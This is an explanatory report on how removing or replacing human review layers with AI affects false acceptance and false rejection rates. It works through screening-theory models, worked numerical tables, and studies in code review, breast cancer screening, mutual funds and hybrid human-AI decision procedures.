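# Does removing human review layers raise or lower organizational error rates when AI is used?

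## What counts as a review layer and as an organizational error?

Many organizations have someone check a decision before it takes effect. A second programmer reads a software change, a second radiologist reads a mammogram, an official goes over a benefit claim, and referees read a paper before a journal publishes it. These checks take time and skilled labour. AI systems can now do much of the reading, and organizations have responded by dropping some human checkers, replacing them with AI, or sending them fewer cases. Economists have studied since the 1980s how the number and arrangement of checkers affect an organization's mistakes, and hospitals and software companies have recently begun to measure what happens when an AI takes part. Their results can be compared only if we know what each of them means by "review" and "error".

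Code review at Node.js, an open-source program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a simple example of a review layer. Anyone may propose a change by opening a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the shared code. At least two collaborators (trusted project members) who did not write the change must approve it before it is merged, though one approval is enough after seven days. Any collaborator can block the change by objecting with reasons, and whoever approves it accepts responsibility for it.

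The pull request is a *proposal*, something the organization must accept or reject. A proposal is good if the organization would want it after learning all the facts, and bad otherwise. Each of the two approvals is a *review layer*, a point where a person or an AI judges a proposal and can change what happens to it.

A reviewer counts as a layer, rather than a source of advice, if it has the power to change the outcome. On GitHub, a website where many projects and companies keep their code, administrators can require a set number of approving reviews, and the site blocks a merge until those reviews are in (GitHub, *About protected branches*). GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, only leaves comments by default. These don't count toward the required approvals, so Copilot is not a layer when used this way. On 1 September 2026, GitHub added an option for administrators to let Copilot's approval count,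 either for a whole organization or only for chosen files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A rule that requires two approvals could then be met by one human and one AI.

Rules also differ on who counts as a reviewer. The highest level of the software-security standard in SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to every change. One of them may be the person who submits the change, so two-party review under SLSA can mean a single review layer, whereas the Node.js rule means two. If an AI submits the change, both humans must be reviewers, unless the organization has granted the AI a standing exception as a "trusted robot".

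### Two errors, and how reviewers combine

An organization can accept a bad proposal (a *false acceptance*) or reject a good one (a *false rejection*). In software, a false acceptance might be a change that opens a security hole, and a false rejection might be a sound repair that is never made. False rejections are much harder to count, because a security hole will probably cause trouble that somebody traces back to the change, while a rejected repair may never come up again.

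*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes a reviewer by two probabilities: *g*, the probability of approving a good proposal, and *b*, the probability of approving a bad one. A reviewer with g = 0.9 and b = 0.2 rejects one good proposal in ten and approves one bad proposal in five. A useful reviewer has g greater than b. A reviewer who approves everything (g = b = 1) or tosses a coin (g = b = 0.5) gives the organization no information. The model is simplified because its reviewers can only approve or reject. Real code reviewers also ask for repairs, and a change they send back often returns improved, so a false rejection in software may only cause a delay.

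The harm one reviewer's mistake does depends on whether other reviewers can correct it. In *serial review*, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, the organization accepts a proposal only if every reviewer approves it. A rule requiring two approvals is serial, or nearly so. Any two Node.js collaborators can approve a change, so an author could in principle keep asking until two agree, but the rule that a single objection blocks the change mostly prevents this. In *parallel review*, or polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a proposal that one reviewer rejects can still be accepted by another. Academic journals as a group work this way, because an author whose paper one journal rejects can send it to the next. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, recalls that two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's now famous paper on pricing financial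 derivatives before one of them relented.

A *committee* falls between the two. It accepts a proposal if some minimum number of its members approve. In a five-member committee, for example, a majority vote requires three approvals. Raising the minimum makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

Having several reviewers works best when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a family asks two friends whether a restaurant opens on Mondays. If one friend walked past last Monday and the other phoned, either could be wrong, but for separate reasons, so two answers of yes are better evidence than one. If both looked at the same outdated web page, their mistakes are correlated, and the second yes adds nothing. Reviewers share mistakes when one is unusually likely to miss the bad proposals that the other misses, or when both reject the same good ones. Frequent agreement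 alone doesn't show this, since two good reviewers will usually agree because both are right. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) compared the votes of 28 language models and found that AI reviewers often share mistakes.

### Why "the error rate" is ambiguous

A hypothetical company receives 1,000 code changes a month, 900 good and 100 bad. Each reviewer approves 90% of good changes (g = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (b = 0.2), and reviewers err independently. While the company requires two approvals, 81% of good changes get both (90% of 90%), as do 4% of bad ones (20% of 20%). The company then drops one reviewer. Later, its programmers adopt AI tools and the number of changes triples, with the same proportion of good and bad.

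| Measure | Two reviewers, 1,000 changes | One reviewer, 1,000 changes | One reviewer, 3,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate (share of bad changes accepted) | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| False rejection rate (share of good changes rejected) | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| All errors, as a share of all changes | 17.5% | 11% | 11% |
| Cost per 1,000 changes, if a false acceptance costs 10 and a false rejection 1 | 211 | 290 | 290 |
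| Errors per month | 175 | 110 | 330 |
| False acceptances per month | 4 | 20 | 60 |

Dropping the reviewer multiplied the false acceptance rate by five and nearly halved the false rejection rate. If every mistake counts the same, the company improved, because good changes far outnumber bad ones and most mistakes are therefore false rejections, but it did worse if a false acceptance counts ten times as much as a false rejection. The break-even ratio is about five to one. After the volume tripled, the company made almost twice as many mistakes a month as it had at the start, even though its overall error rate was lower.

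Screening theory usually works with the cost-weighted measure. Li and Hai, who restate Sah and Stiglitz's theory for AI reviewers, multiply the odds that a proposal is bad by the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. This gives the *cost-weighted odds*, κ (kappa). The *expected loss* is the false rejection rate plus κ times the false acceptance rate. In the example, the odds are one to nine and the cost ratio is ten, so κ is about 1.1, and dropping the reviewer raises the expected loss from 0.23 to 0.32. A safety check before a product launch has a high κ. A first pass through ideas has a low κ, because accepting a bad idea does little harm and a rejected one might have been valuable.

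An organization's error rate can fall while its number of errors rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company as it adopted AI coding tools and the volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The study counted reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, but rose by an estimated factor of 1.4 per developer because each developer was submitting so many more changes. Reverts are also an imperfect count of false acceptances, since they leave out defects that were never found or never undone, and they don't measure false rejections.

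### The labels depend on what is proposed

Whether a mistake is a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on how the proposal is worded. In breast screening, if the proposal is "this scan is normal", a missed cancer is a false acceptance, and recalling a healthy woman for more tests is a false rejection. If the proposal is "recall this woman", the labels are reversed. In a benefits office, if the proposal is "pay this claim", refusing an honest claimant is a false rejection. If the proposal is "this claimant committed fraud", a wrongful accusation is a false acceptance.

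Whether review is serial or parallel also depends on how the proposal is worded. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 screening studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) describe a set-up that recalls a woman if either the AI or the radiologist finds her scan suspicious. This is parallel review of the proposal "recall this woman", but serial review of "this scan is normal", since both have to agree before she goes home. Anyone who applies a theorem about serial review to a hospital first has to specify which proposal is under review.

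The older statistical names, type I and type II error, add to the confusion. Sah and Stiglitz call the acceptance of a bad project a type II error, while Li and Hai, working on the same model four decades later, call it a type I error. Both usages are correct, because Sah and Stiglitz assume by default that a project is good, and Li and Hai assume that it is bad.

### Five changes that go by the name of removing human review

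The same AI can have quite different effects depending on where an organization puts it. In one Scottish screening service, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 arrangements of a single AI system on the scans of 10,889 women. As an extra layer after the usual two human readers, with people reviewing whatever it flagged, the AI led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses and raised recalls by 11.3%. In a simulation, the AI instead stood in for the second human reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a scan needed no recall. Recalls fell by 12.2% and reading work by 37%, and the arrangement still caught every cancer that routine reading had caught. (Cancers that everyone missed would come to light only in later years.)

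The simplest way to remove human review is to delete a layer without replacing it. In serial review, a proposal then needs one fewer approval, so false acceptances rise and false rejections fall, as in the company above. In parallel review, a proposal has one fewer chance of approval, so false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. If the removed reviewer always made the same mistakes as the remaining one, the change lowers wage costs but doesn't affect error rates.

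An organization may instead replace a human with an AI that casts its own vote. The number of layers stays the same, and the outcome depends on the AI's g and b and on whether it errs in the same cases as the remaining human. In most of the screening studies that tried this, a human still had to settle each disagreement between the AI and the radiologist, a step known as *arbitration*. Sossavi and colleagues caution that replacing a reader may just shift effort to arbitration.

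Replacing a second human reviewer with AI advice to the first leaves one vote where there were two, although the organization chart looks similar. The advice helps only to the extent that the AI notices things the human does not and the human weighs it sensibly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person who combined their own judgment and the AI's advice perfectly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. But a person who treats the AI's opinion as new evidence, when it mostly rests on information they already have, counts that information twice. When the overlap is severe, the AI alone does better than the assisted human whenever it is more capable than the unaided human.

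*Triage* means that an AI sorts cases by risk and the sorting determines how many humans review each one. Some screening schemes let the AI clear the lowest-risk scans with no human reading, while a large Swedish trial gave every scan at least one human reader and kept two for the riskiest group. The characteristic failure of triage is a bad case that the AI scores as safe, because that case then gets the least human review, or none.

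Finally, an organization can keep a review layer in its rules while reviewers stop reading the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half of all changes. A careful reviewer may approve silently because there is nothing to say. But as reviewers pay less attention, their g and b both move toward 1, and a serial layer that approves everything stops no more errors than a deleted one. The log still shows an approval, and a colleague who trusts it may read less closely too. The same company also brought in AI reviewers and, late in the study, began to approve some changes automatically. Because it was removing human review in several of these ways at once, we cannot separate their effects using its revert figures.

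## What does screening theory predict when one reviewer is removed?

In a model, we can remove one reviewer, hold everything else fixed, and calculate the effect on each error rate. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built the model for this calculation to study a much larger question: whether a market economy, where one firm may take up an idea that another has turned down, chooses better than a planned economy, where one agency's refusal is final. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) is a working paper that covers the case of two reviewers. Later researchers usually cite its journal version (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986). *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) covers groups of any size.

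### The model

The model assumes that every reviewer has the same g and the same b, and that reviewers err independently. It also assumes that they pass on their votes but not their reasons, and that they share the organization's aims, so when two of them disagree, exactly one has misjudged the proposal. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) dropped the assumption of shared aims in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. They found that requiring unanimous approval pushes an organization toward caution, and that requiring only one approval pushes it toward risk.

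Because the reviewers' errors are independent, n serial reviewers all approve a good proposal with probability gⁿ. Parallel reviewers turn a good proposal away only if all n reject it, which happens with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. For a k-of-n committee, we add the probabilities of exactly k, k + 1, …, n approvals. In the table, p is g for a good proposal and b for a bad one, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n.

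| Arrangement | Probability that the organization accepts the proposal |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | p |
| n serial reviewers | pⁿ |
| n parallel reviewers | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |
| k-of-n committee | sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ |

With the same two reviewers, parallel review accepts more proposals than serial review, good and bad alike. Sah and Stiglitz show that if half the proposals are good, and a bad one loses as much as a good one gains, parallel review earns more when g + b is less than 1, where g and b are a reviewer's chances of accepting a good and a bad proposal. This means that each reviewer rejects more than half the proposals. A worse pool shifts the balance toward serial review. They thought the conditions that favour parallel review were more plausible.

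For committees, Sah and Stiglitz summarize the pool of proposals in a single number, β, which equals the cost-weighted odds κ. When κ is 1, accepting every proposal unread would break even on average. A simple majority is then the best rule, provided that members are as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one. The best number of required approvals rises as the pool gets worse.

### The removal rule

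Two serial reviewers falsely reject a good proposal with probability 1 − g² and falsely accept a bad one with probability b², so the expected loss is 1 − g² + κb². With one reviewer it is 1 − g + κb. Subtracting one from the other, we find that the removal lowers the expected loss exactly when

κ · b(1 − b) < g(1 − g).

Removing a serial reviewer changes the outcome only for proposals that the remaining reviewer approves and the removed one would have rejected. A good proposal falls into this group with probability g(1 − g), and a bad one with probability b(1 − b). The removal helps the organization if the gains from the good proposals in this group exceed the losses from the bad ones. If the two reviewers differ in skill, the condition becomes κ · b₁(1 − b₂) < g₁(1 − g₂), where reviewer 1 stays and reviewer 2 leaves.

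For two parallel reviewers, the inequality reverses. Together they reject a good proposal with probability (1 − g)² and accept a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − b)². By the same subtraction, removing one reviewer lowers the expected loss exactly when κ · b(1 − b) is greater than g(1 − g). Removal now affects only the proposals that the departing reviewer alone would have approved, which the organization no longer accepts.

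If each reviewer approves 80% of good items (g = 0.8) and 25% of bad ones (b = 0.25), removing one of two serial reviewers cuts false rejections from 36% to 20% and raises false acceptances from 6.25% to 25%. These changes equal g(1 − g) = 0.16 and b(1 − b) = 0.1875, so they balance when κ is about 0.85.

Suppose that 1,000 proposals arrive and 300 of them are bad. One reviewer approves 635, 560 good and 75 bad. A second, equally skilled reviewer then rejects 168 of those 635, including 112 good ones. Two-thirds of the second reviewer's rejections are mistakes because the first reviewer has already removed most of the bad proposals. If the organization drops the second review, total errors fall from about 271 to 215, but accepted bad proposals quadruple from about 19 to 75.

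| Arrangement | Good proposals rejected (of 700) | Bad proposals accepted (of 300) | Total errors | Cost, if a false acceptance costs 5 and a false rejection 1 | Proposals read, counting each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two serial reviewers | 252 (36%) | 19 (6.25%) | 271 | 346 | 1,635 |
| One reviewer | 140 (20%) | 75 (25%) | 215 | 515 | 1,000 |
| Two parallel reviewers | 28 (4%) | 131 (43.75%) | 159 | 684 | 1,365 |
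| Majority of three | 73 (10.4%) | 47 (15.6%) | 120 | 307 | 3,000 |

If all errors count the same, κ is 300/700, or about 0.43. This is below the break-even value of 0.85, so the organization does better with one reviewer than with two in series. If a false acceptance counts five times as much as a false rejection, κ rises to about 2.1, and removing a reviewer increases the weighted error total by almost half, from 346 to 515. The two arrangements break even when a false acceptance counts about twice as much as a false rejection, because removing a reviewer lets through 112 more good proposals and 56 more bad ones.

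The table also shows that total errors fall in equal steps, from 271 with two reviewers in series to 215 with one reviewer and 159 with two in parallel. This is because each step adds p(1 − p) to the chance of acceptance, which rises from p² to p and then to 1 − (1 − p)². So whenever dropping a serial reviewer lowers the expected loss, keeping that reviewer and accepting whatever *either* reviewer approves lowers it by twice as much. An organization whose second reviewer blocks too many good proposals could instead let authors appeal a rejection to a second reviewer, which leaves saving money as the remaining argument for removal.

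Removing a reviewer is easier to justify when the chain is longer. Removing one of n serial reviewers lowers the expected loss when κ is below (g/b)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − g)/(1 − b). With the reviewers above, this threshold is about 0.27 for a chain of one, 0.85 for two, 2.7 for three and 8.7 for four. A κ of 2.1 therefore justifies two layers but not three. If κ is below 0.27, the organization would do better to accept everything unread. For example, if only 200 of the 1,000 proposals were bad and all errors counted the same, a lone reviewer would make 210 mistakes, while accepting everything would result in 200.

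### Committees and mixed structures

Removing a reviewer from a purely serial or purely parallel arrangement always reduces one type of error and increases the other. Replacing a three-person majority vote with a single reviewer can increase both. If each reviewer approves good proposals with probability g = 0.8 and bad ones with probability b = 0.25, false rejections rise from 10.4% to 20% and false acceptances from 15.6% to 25%. Both errors rise whenever g is above one half and b is below it, because a majority of three still decides correctly when one member errs in either direction. If reviewers are so lenient that b is above one half, a majority approves bad proposals more often than one person does, so the cut reduces false acceptances.

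An organization that cuts a committee from three reviewers to two has to choose a new voting rule, deliberately or by default. If it still requires two approvals, it now has serial review, and total errors in the example rise from 120 to 271. If it requires only one, it has parallel review and 159 errors. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when the required number of approvals stays the same, a smaller committee accepts fewer proposals, both good and bad. They also find that when a member's two error rates are equal, the best threshold falls by about one approval for every two members who leave.

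Sah gives a simple way to find the best threshold. For each possible number of approvals, the organization calculates the probability that a proposal with that many approvals is good. The best threshold is the smallest number at which the expected gain from accepting is positive. In the three-person committee above, that number is two for any κ between about 0.23 and 2.7, so a majority vote is best both when the two kinds of error do equal harm and when a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection.

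Organizations can also combine serial and parallel review. Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, analysed the full range of structures between the two and proved how to build the most reliable structure for a given number of reviewers. They applied their method to a bank, where such hybrids are common.

An example with four reviewers shows why the position of the person removed matters. If a proposal must pass two stages, each with two reviewers, and needs one approval at each stage, the organization falsely rejects 7.8% of good proposals and falsely accepts 19.1% of bad ones, using the same g and b as before. If a proposal instead has two routes to acceptance, each with two reviewers who must both approve, the rates are 13.0% and 12.1%. Either way, four people do better than one on both errors. *Complexity and Organizational Architecture* attributes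 the improvement to an S-shaped relation between the individual's performance and the organization's, in which a mixed structure can make high approval probabilities higher and low ones lower.

Removing one of the four reviewers from the two-stage arrangement leaves one stage dependent on a single person, so false rejections triple to 23.2% and false acceptances fall to 10.9%. Removing one from the two-route arrangement leaves one route needing only a single approval, so false rejections fall to 7.2% and false acceptances more than double, to 29.7%. We can't tell which of these has happened from an organization chart that lists four reviewers before and three after.

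Nesting such structures inside each other reduces both errors further. If a group of four replaces each reviewer in the two-stage structure, the resulting sixteen reviewers reject 1.2% of good proposals and accept 12.0% of bad ones. With sixty-four reviewers, the rates are 0.03% and 5.1%. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, similarly proved that enough unreliable electrical switches, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as its designer wants.

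Sah objects that the theorem is of little use to organizations because perfect reliability requires an unlimited number of components, and therefore an unlimited cost. Sah adds that people distort information when they pass it on, so a human organization might stay fallible even if its staff were unpaid. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an ordinary committee, without the theorem's clever wiring, also approaches perfection as it grows, provided that the required share of approvals lies between b and g. AI reviewers have made large committees much cheaper than when Sah wrote, but the result also requires components that fail independently, and the AI reviewers that Li and Hai studied often fail together.

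### What reviewing costs

If reading cost nothing, no organization would need to remove a useful reviewer, because it could always combine the votes in a way that did at least as well as ignoring one of them. Reviewing costs are therefore central to Sah and Stiglitz's theory. In serial review, the second person reads only what the first approved. Two serial reviewers in the example do 1,635 readings rather than 2,000, so removing one saves 635. In parallel review, the second person reads only what the first rejected, so removing one reviewer saves 365 readings.

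These savings can reverse the removal rule's result. When a false acceptance cost five times as much as a false rejection, dropping the serial reviewer raised the cost of errors by 169 units, where one unit is the cost of a false rejection. Removal still lowers the total cost if each reading costs more than about 0.27 units. For instance, if rejecting a good proposal costs the organization $1,000, the break-even cost of a reading is about $270.

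In every arrangement that Sah and Stiglitz consider, the best number of reviewers falls as reviewing becomes more expensive. A better pool of proposals calls for fewer serial layers but more parallel reviewers, since each additional parallel reviewer accepts good proposals that the others missed. When committee members become more expensive, the best response is to reduce the number of members faster than the number of approvals required.

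Reviewers cause the least delay when they vote simultaneously as a committee and the most when they review in series. The delay from serial review strengthens the case for cutting a layer where a late decision is worth little. Arbitration is a compromise in which a third reviewer reads only the proposals on which the first two disagree. It produces the same decisions as a majority of three, but takes about 2,340 readings instead of 3,000 for 1,000 proposals.

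### Why a lone reviewer should apply a different standard

The removal rule holds g and b fixed. But reviewers can choose how much evidence to demand, and the right amount depends on who else is reviewing.

In serial review, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other reviewer approves, and that approval is evidence that the proposal is good. Each reviewer should therefore judge proposals as if κ were multiplied by b/g, which makes it smaller. With the figures above and a κ of 2.1, each of the two reviewers should act as if κ were 0.67. If one is removed, the other should use the full 2.1 and so become stricter.

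In parallel review, a reviewer's vote matters only if the colleague rejects the proposal. This multiplies κ by (1 − b)/(1 − g), or 3.75 in the example, so parallel reviewers should be strict, and a reviewer whose colleague is removed should become less strict. Sah gives the same explanation without algebra. A parallel reviewer knows that nobody will check an approval, and that some proposals arrive because another reviewer has already rejected them.

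Adjusting the acceptance standard can undo part of the damage from removing a reviewer. Suppose that a reviewer scores each proposal, and that the scores of good and bad proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the current cut-off gives g = 0.8 and b = 0.25. If a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, the best cut-off for a lone reviewer gives a g of about 0.60 and a b of about 0.10. The total harm from errors is then about 435, compared with 346 for two serial reviewers and 515 for a lone reviewer who keeps the current cut-off. The stricter cut-off undoes almost half of the increase in harm, but the lone reviewer rejects twice as many good proposals as under the current one.

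Sah and Stiglitz show that if a committee member has only a yes-or-no signal, such as a test that passes or fails, and if g is above one half and b is below it, the member's best policy is to vote with the signal, whatever the others do. Such a reviewer has nothing to adjust when another is removed, so the removal rule applies unchanged.

When reviewers can adjust how strictly they judge, the theory's other conclusions can also reverse. With fixed g and b, a better pool of proposals favours parallel review. But in an example from Sah and Stiglitz where reviewers chose their own cut-offs and observation errors were uniformly distributed, parallel review earned more than serial review only if fewer than half the proposals were good. Reviewers became stricter when good proposals were scarce, and strict reviewers do better in parallel.

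Removing a reviewer may also change which proposals people submit. Sah and Stiglitz assume that inventors focus on the kinds of project most likely to be accepted, so an organization's review process influences which proposals it receives. In the example, the number of bad proposals might not stay at 300 after a reviewer leaves.

### A test on mutual funds

The model is hard to test because few organizations record what they turn down. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, are an exception. American funds must report their holdings regularly, and market prices later show how the shares they passed over performed. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used these records for what was then the only large test of the model, covering 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007.

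Csaszar classified the funds from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. A single manager ran 324 of them, several managers decided together in 233 (serial review), and several managers could each buy on their own in 52 (parallel review). A false acceptance meant buying a share that did worse over the next quarter than the average share in the fund's usual range, and a false rejection meant passing over one that did better. To compare funds that invest in different things, Csaszar scored each one against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same range of shares.

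Serial and parallel funds differed in the way Sah and Stiglitz had predicted. Parallel funds bought 30% to 50% more shares than serial funds. Their false rejection score was about 0.16 standard deviations lower, and their false acceptance score was higher by a similar amount. Csaszar estimated that improving one of these scores by 0.15, with nothing else changed, would raise an annual return from 10% to 11.3%. Still, structure alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either error.

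The evidence on removal is weaker. Funds with one manager fell between the other two groups on both errors, as screening theory predicts, but they differed so little from the serial funds that chance could explain the gap. Csaszar also compared different funds with each other, rather than the same fund before and after it lost a manager, so some other difference between the funds could explain the results. Structure made no difference to errors in *selling* shares, which managers described as a semi-automatic process. This counts against the possibility that serial funds had more cautious managers, since we would expect their caution to affect sales too.

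When Csaszar added the two error scores together, the total was close to zero for all three groups, so none of them did better overall than random selection. The model predicts this for reviewers whose g is barely higher than their b, because people who can hardly tell good from bad can only trade one error for the other. Share prices are unusually hard to predict, and Csaszar expects structure to matter more where outcomes are less random. Because total errors were about equal and both kinds are equally costly to a fund, the natural choice is the cheapest arrangement, a single manager, which just over half the funds had.

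## When can an AI take a human reviewer's place without more errors?

Removing a serial reviewer lowers one error rate and raises the other. Replacing the reviewer with an AI leaves both rates unchanged if the AI has the same g and b as the human it replaces and errs independently of the human who stays.

An AI will rarely match a person on both numbers. Suppose it approves good proposals with probability g₂ and bad ones with probability b₂. Since both members of the pair must approve, the swap lowers the expected loss exactly when

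g(g₂ − g) > κ · b(b₂ − b).

If both humans have g = 0.8 and b = 0.25, as before, and the AI is ten percentage points more lenient (g₂ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.35), replacing one human with the AI cuts false rejections from 36% to 28% and raises false acceptances from 6.25% to 8.75%. This is an improvement if κ is below 3.2. The AI's leniency does little harm because the remaining human still rejects three-quarters of the bad proposals that the AI approves.

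### How good must a lone reviewer be?

Many organizations keep one human reviewer and let the AI advise but not vote. To match the error rates of two humans reviewing in series, the assisted reviewer would have to approve 64% of good proposals and only 6.25% of bad ones. Any reviewer can reach the 6.25% by becoming stricter, but will then reject more good proposals too, so we need a measure that separates skill from strictness.

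Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides one. It uses the same two bell curves of scores, and the same cut-off (or *threshold*), as the earlier example of a lone reviewer who becomes stricter. The reviewer's *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formula, which in the notation of screening theory is

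d′ = z(g) − z(b).

The function z converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For one human reviewer, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is about 1.52. For the pair, z(0.64) is 0.358 and z(0.0625) is −1.534, so d′ is about 1.89. The lone reviewer's d′ therefore has to rise from 1.52 to 1.89 to match the pair. On an even mix of good and bad proposals, with the best threshold, this would raise the share judged correctly from 78% to 83%.

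In principle, a mediocre AI could replace one of two serial human reviewers without adding errors. If the AI's scores are independent of the remaining human's, and the human combines the two ideally, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their individual d′ values. An AI with a d′ of 1.13 would then be enough, though alone it would judge only about 71% of evenly mixed proposals correctly. The requirement is this low because two serial humans pass on votes rather than scores, which loses information. If they pooled their scores, they would reach a d′ of 2.14. But people seldom combine advice ideally, and the AI may rely on the same evidence as they do.

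### Moving the threshold is not an improvement

Most AI classifiers produce a score, and the organization chooses the minimum score for approval. The table shows how this choice affects two reviewers with different sensitivity.

| Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals accepted, d′ = 1.52 | Good proposals accepted, d′ = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 89% |
| 12.5% | 64% | 77% |
| 6.25% | 49% | 64% |

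Changing the threshold moves a reviewer up or down within one column, while better discrimination moves it to the right. A supplier could truthfully announce that a new version of its AI approves half as many bad proposals, even if it had only raised the threshold and the AI now rejected many more good ones. A buyer has to see both error rates to tell a higher threshold from better discrimination.

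Dong and colleagues tested whether language models use a software tool only when they should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same average accuracy across cases that did and didn't call for the tool (65% and 64%). But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues could also shift a model's threshold by adjusting its internal activity, without significantly changing its sensitivity. This raised the accuracy of models that had acted too rarely and lowered the accuracy of those that had acted too often.

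An AI reviewer's threshold for rejecting work can also shift without anyone intending it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied only the attached account of how another AI had supposedly checked its work. As the account became more detailed, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although their d′ (a measure of how well they told sound recommendations from flawed ones) did not decline. They caught nearly all the flawed recommendations throughout, but the share of sound ones they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Three open-weight models (whose parameters are public) accounted for most of the change, while two of Anthropic's Claude models changed little. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed recommendations,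 the detailed account would be worth having only if a false acceptance did about fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

An organization can also let an AI's vote decide when to call in a second human. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a simple procedure of this kind:

1. A human and an AI judge the case independently.
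2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second human decides.

This is a majority vote of three in which the AI holds one seat and the second human votes only when needed. Let p be the probability that a human is right and m the probability that the AI is right. The tree reaches the right answer if the first human and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second human sides with that one. If all errors are independent,

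accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m.

The first human always takes part and the second only after a disagreement, so the average number of human judgments per case is

cost = 2 − [pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)].

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.9, the accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 92.8%, and the process takes an average of 2 − 0.74 = 1.26 human judgments. A majority vote of three humans, with the third voting only to break ties, is right 89.6% of the time and takes an average of 2.32 human judgments. The AI alone is right 90% of the time and takes none.

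The tree overrules the AI only when both humans disagree with it, so it beats the AI only if two humans who agree with each other are better evidence than the AI. A human who is right 80% of the time has odds of four to one, so two independent humans who agree have odds of sixteen to one. The AI is 90% accurate, which is nine to one, so overruling it reduces errors. Once the AI's accuracy passes 94%, which is sixteen to one, overruling it adds errors. If each human is right only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 69%.

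These formulas treat both kinds of error alike. The next table separates them, again using 1,000 proposals, 300 of them bad, and human reviewers with g = 0.8 and b = 0.25. The AI approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, and all errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Total errors | Cost, if a false acceptance costs 5 and a false rejection 1 | Human readings |
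|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two serial humans | 252 | 19 | 271 | 346 | 1,635 |
| One human | 140 | 75 | 215 | 515 | 1,000 |
| AI, then one human, in series | 196 | 8 | 204 | 234 | 660 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 50 | 30 | 80 | 200 | 1,272 |
| AI alone | 70 | 30 | 100 | 220 | 0 |

With an AI this good, replacing the second serial human reduces both kinds of error and saves almost a thousand readings. The tree makes the fewest errors in total, but it accepts more bad proposals than two serial humans do. If the AI's threshold is set so that it rejects everything, both humans must approve, and the tree becomes serial review. Any looser threshold accepts more proposals, both good and bad, up to the point where the AI approves everything and one human approval is enough, as in parallel review. In this example, the AI and one human in series are the better choice once a false acceptance is more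 than about six and a half times as bad as a false rejection.

The last row weakens the case for keeping the humans. The tree makes 20 fewer errors than the AI alone but requires 1,272 human readings, or about 65 for each error avoided. The organization could also raise the AI's threshold until it accepted only 6.25% of bad proposals, as two serial humans do. If its scores follow the bell curves, the AI would still approve about 85% of good proposals, compared with 64% for the two humans.

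### What happened on real cases

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people and a machine had judged the same cases. They recombined the recorded judgments into every possible tree and many three-person majority votes.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a skin microscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier |
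| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Image classifier |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Formula using age and prior offences |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | Statistical forecasting model |
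| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model |

The tree was more accurate than the three-person majority in all six, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) to 10.4 (skin cancer under the microscope). It used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, and it beat majority votes of fifteen people. Berger and colleagues set each machine's threshold where the tree did best, which favours the tree, but the gains held when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

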